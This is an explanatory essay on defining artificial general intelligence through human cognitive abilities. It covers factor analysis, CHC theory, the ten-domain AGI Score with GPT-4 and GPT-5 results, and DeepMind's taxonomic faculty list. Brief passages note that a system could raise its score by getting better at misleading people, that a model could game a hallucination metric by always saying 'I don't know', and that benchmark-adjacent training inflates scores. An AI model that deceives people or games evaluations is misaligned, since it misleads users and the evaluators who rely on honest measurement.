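# Defining general intelligence in machines by human cognitive abilities, and what such definitions miss

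## How mental tests produce a map of human abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with something like the full range of human mental ability, as opposed to one that only plays chess or only translates. Researchers have used the term for years without agreeing on what would count as AGI. One approach to defining it is to list the cognitive abilities that people have, then check whether a machine has each of them.

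A psychometric definition takes its list of abilities from the statistical analysis of people's scores on mental tests, while a taxonomic definition compiles its list from research on how cognition works, whether or not people differ in those abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out the leading psychometric definition, which is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the standard map of human abilities in test research. Psychologists drew that map using only evidence of which test scores rise and fall together from one person to the next, and most of the arguments over the definition stem from this.

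### Scores that rise together

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To compute it, a researcher gives two tests to a group and notes how far each person came above or below the group's average on each one. With x and y for those two distances, the correlation is

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

People who score above average on both tests, or below average on both, raise r, and people who score above average on one and below average on the other lower it. The formula uses only distances from the average, so adding ten points to everybody's score on one test doesn't change r.

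In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman calculated such correlations for boys at a preparatory school. He used their ranks in Classics (Latin and Greek), French, English, mathematics and music, and their results on a listening test in which they heard pairs of tones and wrote down which was higher. Every pair of measures correlated positively. Classics correlated with French at 0.83 and with mathematics at 0.70. The lowest correlation, 0.40, was between music and telling tones apart, while music and Classics correlated at 0.63. Spearman concluded that all these activities draw, in different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function". His data covered a few dozen boys at most, and he wrote that the claim needed a far larger basis.

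Scores on different mental tests tend to correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and find it nearly everywhere they look, though the size of the correlations depends on the tests. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, a study of volunteers in a large British health database, the correlations between four short tests ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. The website Clearer Thinking, in results that have not been peer reviewed, compared 62 tests and found that 98% of the 1,891 possible pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.41. Correlations between school subjects tend to be higher. However, *g versus c*, which compares individual with group intelligence, notes that real correlation tables often contain some low, zero or even negative values.

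A correlation of 0.4 is only a tendency. If scores follow a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 people who score above average on one test will also do so on the other, compared with 50 if the tests were unrelated.

### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many test scores by a smaller number of unobserved variables, which psychologists call factors. A made-up example shows the idea. Suppose that a few hundred adults take two verbal tests (vocabulary and reading comprehension) and two spatial ones. In mental rotation they pick out the drawing that shows the same object turned round; in paper folding they say where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet. The scores correlate like this:

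| | Vocabulary | Reading | Rotation | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Reading | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Rotation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Folding | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

In the table, the two verbal tests correlate strongly with each other, as do the two spatial tests. The correlation between verbal and spatial tests is weaker but still present. A natural guess is that one unobserved variable influences both verbal scores and another influences both spatial scores.

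A loading measures how strongly a test score depends on a factor. If each test has a loading of 0.8 on its pair's factor, the model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 within each pair, as in the table. To get the 0.32 across pairs, the two factors must correlate at 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The loading of 0.8 and the factor correlation of 0.5 are therefore enough to reproduce all six correlations. Real data never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the loadings that come closest.

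The verbal and spatial factors still correlate at 0.5, so the same analysis can be repeated on them. This gives a general factor, or g, which accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. If both lower factors depend on g equally, each loads on it at about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5), and each test loads on g at 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.57. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between people that the factor accounts for. In the example, g accounts for about a third of the differences on each test (0.57² ≈ 0.32), and the verbal or spatial factor accounts for about another third. The rest comes from whatever is specific to that test and from chance on the day.

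The same arithmetic works on real figures from the UK Biobank study. Its four tests had loadings on g of 0.55 for visual patterns, 0.53 for verbal and numerical reasoning, 0.63 for matching symbols to digits, and −0.79 for joining up numbers and letters in order. The last loading is negative because a longer time is a worse result. The average of the four squared loadings is 40%, which is the share the study reports for g. Patrick Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, a chapter written for the OECD, puts g's share for any one test at 30 to 70%.

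These are percentages of the differences between people. A g of 40% does not mean that 40% of a person's thinking during a puzzle is general intelligence, and psychologists still dispute whether g corresponds to any single thing in the brain. The results also depend on which tests are included. Wendy Johnson, who helped to build a rival map with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors, wrote in a passage Kyllonen quotes that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it". A battery with no listening tests will never produce a hearing factor, and a test on which everybody scored the same would have no distances from the average to correlate.

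### From Spearman to CHC theory

Spearman had already noticed that one common function did not explain everything that closely related tests shared. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, he calculated that only 74% of what each pair had in common was shared across the two languages, and the other 26% was specific to Latin or to French. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to a larger group of college students and found evidence for seven narrower abilities, including word fluency, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. For a time this seemed to refute Spearman, but later researchers showed that the two findings are compatible if general and narrower factors are placed at different levels, as in the example above.

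Raymond Cattell and John Horn instead distinguished fluid ability from crystallised ability. *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) defines fluid ability as one that depends relatively little on what a person already knows and underlies abstract reasoning and problem-solving. Crystallised ability depends heavily on existing knowledge, most of which comes from the surrounding culture. People who are strong in one tend to be strong in the other, so the correlations alone are weak evidence for separating them. Changes with age are better evidence, because fluid ability peaks earlier and then declines, while crystallised ability holds up. Horn later added other broad abilities, such as short-term memory and visual processing.

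In a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test data from almost a century of research and used them to build a model with three levels, or strata. Kyllonen notes that Carroll decided which factors from different studies were the same mainly by informed but subjective judgement of what the tests had in common. His peers were still impressed. According to McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, Horn compared the book to Mendeleev's periodic table.

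The two theories were merged partly for convenience. In 1999 one publisher was preparing two intelligence tests based on overlapping theories, and Richard Woodcock, who helped write one of the tests, got Horn and Carroll to accept a joint label for the theory behind both. McGrew, who worked with both men, likens the merger to an arranged marriage. Horn and Carroll never agreed about g. Carroll kept it at the top of his model, while Horn left it out because he thought it was a statistical abstraction. Both were annoyed at how quickly people took the label as a sign of consensus, and McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

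Critics have also called the evidence circular, because test-makers designed the Woodcock-Johnson tests around the theory and then used data from those tests to confirm it. McGrew accepts this criticism of the early years but considers it moot today. Part of his evidence is an analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. This is good evidence that the theory fits more than one company's tests, but weaker evidence that it would fit tests designed without it, because McGrew himself says CHC theory became the basis of most major individually administered intelligence tests.

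In its usual form the map has g at the top. Below it come the broad abilities: Carroll had eight, and *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* reports that leading CHC experts now see support for perhaps as many as 20. At the base are the narrow abilities, 80 or so on Kyllonen's count. Fluid reasoning, for example, is a broad ability, and one of the narrow abilities under it is induction, which means working out a rule from examples, as in a puzzle that asks which of five figures is the odd one out. Under crystallised ability comes lexical knowledge, or how many words a person knows; a test-taker might name pictures of familiar and then less familiar objects. Visual processing includes visualisation. One old test of it asks people to imagine a wooden block that someone paints red and then cuts into 27 small cubes, and to work out how many of the cubes have exactly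 one red side. (Six.)

Tests differ widely in how much they depend on g. McGrew analysed 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 and found loadings on g from 0.25 to 0.86, with 35 of the tests at 0.50 or higher.

### What a test score means

A raw score, say 30 right answers out of 40, means little by itself, because the questions might have been easy. To give it meaning, test-makers norm the test by giving it to a large sample of people who resemble the population and recording how the scores spread out. The third edition of the Woodcock-Johnson tests used a sample of 8,818 people, aged two to over 90, matched to the United States census by region, community size, sex, race, education and occupation.

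Later test-takers are scored by comparison with a group who took the test earlier. A person's percentile is the percentage of that group who scored lower. If 840 people out of 1,000 got fewer than 30 answers right, a score of 30 is at the 84th percentile. IQ scores express the same ranking on a scale where the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, so the 84th percentile is an IQ of roughly 115.

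A score on a normed test is a rank within a comparison group. Someone at the 84th percentile did better than about 84% of that group. The percentile is not the share of questions they answered correctly or the share of human abilities they have, and the same number of correct answers might be only average among university graduates. Test-makers never listed everything a mind can do and measured how much of it each person had, because they only needed to tell people apart, for example to decide which pupils needed help or which recruits should train as pilots.

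A test can distinguish people only if their scores differ. If 600 of the 1,000 people had answered all 40 questions correctly, the test could not measure any differences in ability among those 600. This loss of information, when most test-takers get the top score, is called a ceiling effect. Spearman met a version of this problem in 1904 with a graded scale of sensory differences that Francis Galton had recommended. Some of Spearman's subjects could make out even the finest step, so the scale could not measure how much keener their senses were, while many normal people failed at the coarse end.

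### Why AI researchers took up the map

AI researchers have mostly tested systems on tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, argued that this suits specialised systems but fails for general ones, because a system can do a task without having the ability a person would need for it. He suggested that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, one could fairly say that the research team had won. A general system has to cope with problems its makers did not foresee, so evaluating it requires knowing its abilities. He noted that the idea of trying human intelligence tests for this purpose is as old as AI itself.

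CHC theory offered a ready-made list for this. The list is broad, and psychologists have already tried out tests for each entry on thousands of people. Kyllonen valued the framework chiefly because it gives a reason for choosing some tasks over others, which a benchmark lacks if its designers included whatever they thought of. There was also a precedent outside psychology. The United States Department of Labor rates more than 950 occupations on how much they require each of 52 abilities, and the cognitive part of its list largely agrees with CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence" and give similar reasons for using it, namely a century of factor analysis, a hierarchy that breaks general intelligence into parts, and a large stock of tests for those parts.

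Researchers who agree on the map still disagree about which parts of it apply to machines. Kyllonen, who was thinking about AI and future jobs, saw little use in testing machines for memory, hearing or processing speed, and wanted to add emotional intelligence and collaboration. Hendrycks and colleagues kept memory, hearing and processing speed because they wanted to know how close a machine comes to a well-educated adult.

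## The psychometric definition: ten domains taken from CHC theory

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues turned CHC theory's classification of human abilities into a checklist for machines. The paper's 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models; the former Google chief Eric Schmidt; and Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who worked with Horn and Carroll. They define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning how many kinds of thinking it can do and how well it does them.

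Two people could accept that sentence and still disagree about which abilities count and how well a system must perform. The paper therefore splits cognition into ten domains, each of which corresponds to one or more broad abilities in CHC theory, and gives each domain 10 points. It divides each domain's points among narrower abilities, and a system earns them by reaching a stated standard. The total is the AGI Score, which runs from 0 to 100%.

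The definition covers only cognition, so a machine can meet it without having a body or making money. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. They use separate terms for two other kinds of system, either of which might arrive before or after AGI. Replacement AI does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. Recursive AI could carry out all of AI research by itself.

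"A Definition of AGI" deliberately departs from psychology by weighting its ten domains equally. Among people, tests of fluid reasoning predict performance on other mental tests well, so a psychologist who wanted a single number would have reason to give them more weight. The paper gives reasoning the same 10 points as hearing or speed because this correlation may not hold for AI systems. The caution is sensible, but the resulting AGI Score uses only the list of abilities that factor analysis produced and leaves out its measure of how strongly those abilities go together. It adds up the domain scores, whereas Carroll's model had a general factor at the top. A century of data supports the claim that auditory processing is a distinct ability in people, but not the claim that it makes up a tenth of general intelligence.

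### What each domain contains

The table lists the ten domains, their parts and the points for each part, and the scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Parts and points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
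| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, gist 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented answers 4 | 4 | 4 |
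| Visual processing | Perception 4, making images and video 3, visual reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten tasks at 1 point each | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's ten domain scores add up to 57%, but some writers give its total as 58%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), for example, follows an earlier version of the ten-domain paper, and the old figure still appears in one passage of that paper's current version.

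General knowledge starts with common sense, such as knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, or whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking a loaf. In the academic subjects, a system has to get the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at the end of school. That grade often goes to the top fifth of candidates. Full marks require only two of the three sciences, two of the five social sciences and two of the four kinds of history, so a system could know no biology, geography or American history and lose no points. The last category, culture, covers current affairs and popular culture, and is where GPT-5 lost its only point in general knowledge. In one culture task, the grader plays the opening of "White Christmas", stops just before the last word of the title, and asks what comes next.

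The reading and writing domain covers everything from single letters to whole documents. Language models take in text as chunks that often contain several letters. This made it hard for GPT-4 to count the r's in "raspberry", and it scored 0 for letters and words. It also struggled to read and proofread long documents. GPT-5 got full marks.

The mathematics domain covers five areas, from arithmetic to multivariable calculus. Each area has 1 point for rudimentary skill and another for proficiency, which in algebra means solving problems from school competitions. Few people with a degree could do all this on demand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having been to college. The standard is lower in other domains, such as speed, where a system only has to match the average well-educated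 adult. The definition's well-educated adult is therefore a composite who can solve competition algebra problems but has average reaction time.

Working memory means holding information in mind and changing it. In an easy item, the system gets four words, three of them nonsense, and must put the nonsense words in alphabetical order. In a hard one, it watches a film of up to three hours and answers questions about it, including trick questions. One for *Star Wars* is what midichlorian count Ben Kenobi gives for Darth Vader, and the right answer is that nobody in the film discusses it. GPT-5 earned both points for text but only 2 of the other 8 points.

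Long-term memory retrieval covers how quickly and accurately a system can recall what it knows. Some of the points are for fluency tasks, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute. The other 4 points are for not hallucinating, that is, not inventing facts. A grader might ask how Napoleon won his South African campaign, to see whether the system points out that there was none. To earn these 4 points, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the web. Neither model met this requirement.

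The visual processing tasks are naming objects, spotting what is wrong with a picture, drawing diagrams and finding a way through mazes. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clock faces. GPT-5 got neither point. It did better in auditory processing, earning all 4 points for transcribing both clear and noisy recordings of speech as accurately as people do, and 2 of the 3 for a natural speaking voice. It earned nothing for speech sounds (such as judging whether "tref" rhymes with "gref"), rhythm or music.

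The speed domain consists of ten simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers or drawing circles with a virtual mouse. The time a model spends "thinking" counts against it, and GPT-5 often does so for a long time. Both models scored 3 points, for reading, writing and arithmetic.

At least 30 of the 100 points require the system to handle images or sound: 20 in the two perception domains, 8 in working memory and 2 in reasoning. This affects the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-4 as a system that could neither see nor hear. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained, 12 came from vision, hearing and the working-memory tasks that depend on them, and the other 18 came from knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. It gained nothing on long-term memory or speed.

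### How GPT-5 got 7 for reasoning and 0 for memory storage

On-the-spot reasoning is the authors' name for fluid reasoning. GPT-5's 7 points came from five parts.

- Deduction, 2 out of 2. In a typical problem, Mark either went to the gym or visited his teacher last night. He visits his teacher only by appointment, and he had none. If he drove, he didn't go to the gym. It follows that he went to the gym and didn't drive. Getting 86% of such problems right, which is about the human level, is normally enough for both points.
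- Induction, 2 out of 4. The authors use Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person sees a grid of figures with one missing and has to find the rule that fills the gap. They give the system two private sets of these puzzles and work out its average percentile among people. Below the 50th percentile it earns nothing, from the 50th up to the 90th it earns 1 point, and from the 90th upwards it earns 2. They do this once with the puzzles as pictures and once with the puzzles described in words.
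- Theory of mind, 2 out of 2. This is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till; the crisps inside are mouldy. Does she know? The system has to reach the human level on two benchmarks, 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other.
- Planning, 1 out of 1. One task is to fit four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik into a fortnight, seeing a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14 and using only direct flights, all of which go through London. (Start in Reykjavik, and count each travel day for both cities.) The standard is 90% on two benchmarks.
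- Adaptation, 0 out of 1. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies. They learn only whether each choice was right, and the rule changes without warning. A system needs fewer than 15 errors.

Quite different results can produce the same total for induction. GPT-5 would get 2 points if it scored between the 50th and 90th percentiles in both the verbal and visual formats, or if it beat 90% of people on the verbal puzzles but scored below average on the visual ones.

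GPT-4 scored 0 on all five parts, and the authors call its reasoning ability negligible. That claim is stronger than their thresholds can support, because a zero means only that a system fell short of the standard, not that it fell far short. A system that got 84% on both theory-of-mind benchmarks would score 0 on that part, and so would one that guessed.

The zero for long-term memory storage is easier to interpret. The grader gives the system new information, exposes it to 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then tests what it remembers in a new session. The information might be a 3,000-word story, a phone number, the hobbies of some fictional people, a named cipher, or a user's wish to sign formal emails with "Best". The system can't use search or other outside tools.

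A model like GPT-5 cannot do this on its own. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. What a user says goes into the context window, the text the model can process at one time, and each new session starts with an empty window. So GPT-5 can explain who Napoleon was and score 9 for general knowledge, yet lose a phone number a user gave it as soon as the session ends. Developers compensate with very long context windows and search tools, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as workarounds that hide the weakness.

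All 10 points in this domain depend on one capacity that GPT-5 lacks, so it scored zero. A single engineering advance could therefore add most of those points at once.

### Tasks for a grader, in place of a dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, with a few examples of each, and leave people to judge whether a system can do them, whereas an AI benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions with an answer key. They also refer to many existing benchmarks and set pass marks for them. They say that passing a benchmark is generally necessary but not sufficient for solving the task, though in their appendices they often accept a pass as sufficient. Top grades in the Advanced Placement exams, more than 95% on a well-known set of arithmetic word problems, and 4 out of 6 for essays from an American graduate admissions test are each enough for the relevant points, provided that the system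 has not memorised the material and can cope with small changes to it.

One advantage of this approach is that graders can rephrase benchmark questions or write new ones. This matters because companies sometimes train models on questions very close to those in a public benchmark, which inflates the models' scores. A better benchmark can also replace an old one without any change to the definition. Finally, graders can use judgement to recognise when a model passes a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question in SimpleQA would have a hallucination rate of zero, but no sensible grader would call that accurate recall.

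Hendrycks and colleagues give up repeatability. They accept that different people will arrive at different scores, and they expect readers to decide whose grading looks reasonable. Some standards are exact, such as a limit of 5.83% on wrongly transcribed words in clear speech, but others depend on judgments such as whether a voice sounds natural. Outsiders also can't repeat the induction test exactly, because its puzzles are private.

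The scores also change in large steps. Avoiding hallucinations is worth 4 points or none, and visual perception goes straight from 2 points to 4. Two or three borderline decisions could shift the total by several points, so a gap between 57 and 60 would not be meaningful, unlike the gap between 27 and 57.

### How the list differs from CHC theory

The authors took their version of the theory mainly from a 2018 chapter by Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew, and they note in their appendices which CHC abilities lie behind most of the tasks. Much of the CHC structure remains. Reading and writing, working memory, visual processing and auditory processing keep the same or nearly the same names. Quantitative knowledge becomes mathematics, and fluid reasoning becomes on-the-spot reasoning. Long-term memory storage corresponds to what Schneider and McGrew call learning efficiency, and long-term memory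 retrieval to what they call retrieval fluency.

Two of the ten domains combine abilities that CHC theory treats as separate. General knowledge combines the broad knowledge that people pick up from their culture with specialist knowledge. Speed combines processing speed, reaction speed and a little of the speed of bodily movement. If these abilities are counted separately, the ten domains draw on thirteen of the broad abilities in CHC theory.

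Hendrycks and colleagues leave out smell, touch and most of bodily movement. They say that they excluded physical abilities on purpose, and almost all that remains of them is the mouse-drawing task in the speed domain. The choice is understandable, since nobody thinks that a professor who loses her sense of smell becomes less intelligent. But people don't think that about hearing either, and a well-educated deaf adult would lose at least 12 points on this scale. Emotional intelligence, which Schneider and McGrew included tentatively, has no domain of its own. Social abilities are instead spread over several domains, with reading facial expressions under visual processing, for example, and theory of mind under reasoning.

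Parts of the definition go beyond CHC theory. Common sense is a borderline case. The authors link it to general verbal information, a narrow CHC ability that covers facts most people in a culture know, but they extend it to intuitions about physics and about right and wrong. They place theory of mind, planning and adaptation under fluid reasoning but match none of them to a narrow CHC ability. Retrieval fluency in CHC theory is how easily ideas come to mind, and the authors also require the answers to be true. The definition also includes the quality of a synthetic voice, which has no counterpart in the theory.

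Leaving common sense aside, these five additions carry 11 of the 100 points: 4 for avoiding hallucinations, 3 for voice, 2 for theory of mind, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. They did not come from the century of factor analysis that the authors cite for the rest of the list, so the case for including them rests on the authors' view of what a general intelligence needs. Nearly every healthy adult can do most of these things, so people designing tests to measure differences in ability had little reason to cover them.

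Making images is also an odd case. The authors link it to imagery, the ability to picture things in the mind, but they admit that a person usually needs a pencil or some other tool to show somebody a complicated picture, whereas an AI system can compute one directly. They keep the task because they think turning an abstract idea into a new image is an important part of intelligence today, and they treat the result as a stand-in for imagination.

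### What the authors concede, and how old the scores are

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their list is not exhaustive, and their knowledge tests sample a few subjects. Their examples are all in English, and those on culture lean heavily towards the United States. They also think that many other choices of weights are possible and that some could be reasonable.

They also warn that the AGI Score can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage would look almost finished, yet it would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing a system's cognitive profile, meaning its results for each ability, along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* goes further and argues against averaging the domains in this way.

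The published scores are now old. In August 2026 the project's website still gave results only for GPT-4 (27%), released in March 2023, and GPT-5 (57%), released in August 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of AGI forecasts from April 2026, used the same figures. GPT-5's score is not an estimate for the systems of late 2026. Most of the tasks are public, so anyone willing to spend the time could grade a newer model.

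When the paper came out, its 33 authors thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year. They still saw hallucinations, learning from experience, abstract reasoning, intuitive physics and memory for places as hard problems. One of them, Adam Khoja, was fairly optimistic about solving these problems. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took AI's actual score to suggest that it was already halfway to AGI and that ordinary research and engineering would cover most of the rest.

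The points in GPT-5's score of 57% reflect how the definition divides up cognition, not how hard each part is to build, so the score doesn't show that GPT-5 is about halfway to general intelligence. Of the 43 points it lacked, 16 were for long-term memory and 7 were for speed. A researcher who thinks that learning from experience needs a new kind of model will expect the remaining progress to take much longer than one who thinks a few more years of engineering will produce it. Khoja put the chance of a score of at least 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later comment on his essay with Hiscott, he said that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

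## The taxonomic definition: ten faculties taken from cognitive science

Five months after Hendrycks and colleagues published their checklist, Google DeepMind released another list of ten, compiled without factor analysis. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name ten "cognitive faculties" that they think a general intelligence needs, and propose giving machines and a large sample of people the same tests of each. This follows the company's 2023 Levels of AGI framework, which proposed a series of stages towards general intelligence and assessed both how capable and how general a system is. One of the paper's 13 authors is Shane Legg, who came up with the term AGI in 2001 without knowing that Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

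The authors complain that earlier proposals, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

### Where the list comes from

Burnell and colleagues drew on evidence from experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. None of these sources depends on differences between healthy adults.

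In a typical experiment, a psychologist gives the same people two versions of a task and compares their performance. People take longer to name the colour of the ink when blue ink spells out "red" than when it spells out "blue". The delay is evidence for inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual response. It would still be evidence if everyone slowed down by the same amount, but a factor analyst couldn't use it then, because factor analysis relies on differences between people.

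Patients who have lost one ability but kept another show that the two are separate, which is not apparent in people who have both. The paper cites a 1980 study in which Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that people with amnesia could learn a new skill, reading mirror-reversed words, and keep it. Findings like this support listing skills and facts separately. The paper also cites research on visual agnosia, a condition in which people can see but can't recognise objects, to support separating the ability to detect lines and colours from the ability to recognise things.

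Brain imaging can show that two tasks draw on different regions, and computational models specify the steps a task requires. David Marr and Ellen Hildreth, for example, worked out in 1980 how a visual system could calculate where the edges are in an image.

Much of this research is about how the brain works, but the list describes only what a system can do. Psychologists usually split memory into short-term and long-term, but the list doesn't, because a machine may not share those mechanisms. It covers how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, made the storage and the retrieval of long-term memories two of their ten domains.

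### Eight basic faculties and two composite ones

The paper calls eight of the faculties the building blocks of cognition. It treats problem solving and social cognition as composites, since each requires several of the others at once. An appendix breaks the ten down into more than 40 abilities, many of which have parts of their own.

| Faculty | What it covers | Examples from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
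| Perception | Taking in sights, sounds and text | Edge detection, object recognition, telling speakers apart |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions | Choosing words, tone of voice, tool use |
| Attention | Focusing on some sights, sounds or thoughts and not others | Ignoring distractions, noticing something new |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Forming concepts, learning from rewards, learning by watching |
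| Memory | Keeping track of information over time | Facts, events, skills, forgetting |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Planning, inhibition, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in particular domains | Fluid reasoning, intuitive physics, scientific discovery |
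| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Theory of mind, cooperation, negotiation |

A psychologist would seldom test some of these abilities to tell healthy adults apart. Edge detection means noticing the contrast between light and dark parts of an image, which lets a person see where a white cup ends and a dark table begins. Stimulus-driven attention makes someone look up from a book when a glass breaks in the next room. The paper describes a balance between this kind of attention and concentration, because a person who concentrates too narrowly misses sudden changes, while one who responds to every noise gets nothing done.

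Observational learning is picking up a skill by watching someone else, as a new employee might learn to use the office coffee machine. The taxonomy also includes forgetting, because a memory works better if it discards what is wrong or out of date. Someone who has moved house, for example, is better off if the old postcode no longer comes to mind first. Hendrycks and colleagues give 10 points for storing new information but none for forgetting.

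Most of the abilities in CHC theory also appear in this taxonomy, though often less prominently. Fluid reasoning is one of five kinds of problem solving. The taxonomy classes working memory as an executive function because it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Reading comes under perception and writing under generation. Planning and adapting to a changed rule are worth 1 point each in the AGI Score, but here they help make up a whole faculty.

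The taxonomy has no general factor above the ten faculties. To explain how the faculties work together, the paper cites the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, who attribute the positive manifold (the positive correlations among scores on different cognitive tests) to overlapping mental processes instead of a single general ability.

Some entries have only a loose human counterpart. Language models take in text directly, whereas people see it or feel it in braille. The authors count this direct intake as perception and ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. They also include control of a body or robot, most of which Hendrycks and colleagues left out. The authors give no details for touch and smell because it's unclear how much these senses matter to intelligent behaviour. They add that a system may not need every sense to behave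 intelligently, which leaves open how to grade a system that can't hear.

The paper also includes deception and persuasion in social cognition, and notes that both could count as harmful. A system could therefore raise its score by getting better at misleading people.

### From test scores to a profile

The protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The test questions should stay private, so that no model has been trained on them, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in difficulty and include some that people find easy and machines find hard. They should also vary in format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores by itself. Testers should evaluate the whole system, including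 its built-in tools.

Testers then give the same tasks to people, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least the equivalent of an American high-school education. It is meant to capture the full range of human ability, but the tests should also show how a system will cope with real situations, which often call for things that people learn at school. Systems are therefore compared with actual people, rather than with the composite well-educated adult behind the AGI Score. The paper doesn't specify the sample's size or country, and the country could matter a good deal for questions about history or social norms.

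In the last stage, testers build a cognitive profile by working out the system's percentile within the human sample for each faculty. A percentile is not very informative when nearly everyone in the sample gets full marks.

This calculation needs a single score per faculty. Testers could simply combine the results from all of a faculty's tasks, but the paper suggests that item response theory might work better. This is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. Whichever method testers use, the paper recommends that they report how uncertain each score is, because a task may be badly written or measure something other than the intended faculty, and a model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts.

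### What the sample profiles mean

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three imaginary systems.

- **Below the human median on at least one faculty.** The system has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations.
- **Above the median on all ten.** It can match the cognitive abilities of at least half the sample and will probably do well in many real situations.
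- **At the 99th percentile on all ten.** It can match almost anyone in the sample in every faculty. The authors would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

They considered a stricter test in which a system must equal or beat the best human score on every faculty, and one of their illustrations shows a system that passes it. They object that the uncertainty in a maximum score is hard to quantify. They don't say which of the illustrated profiles would count as AGI.

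The claim about matching half the sample holds for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. A system exactly at the median on every faculty equals or beats a person on all ten only if that person is at or below the median on every one. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in 11 meets that condition. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024.

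By the same arithmetic, with correlations of 0.5, one adult in 11 would beat the median on all ten faculties. The other ten would have the profile that the authors associate with significant weaknesses. That is plausible, since most people do struggle at something. But the authors write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging behind means scoring below the median, most humans can't match that generality either.

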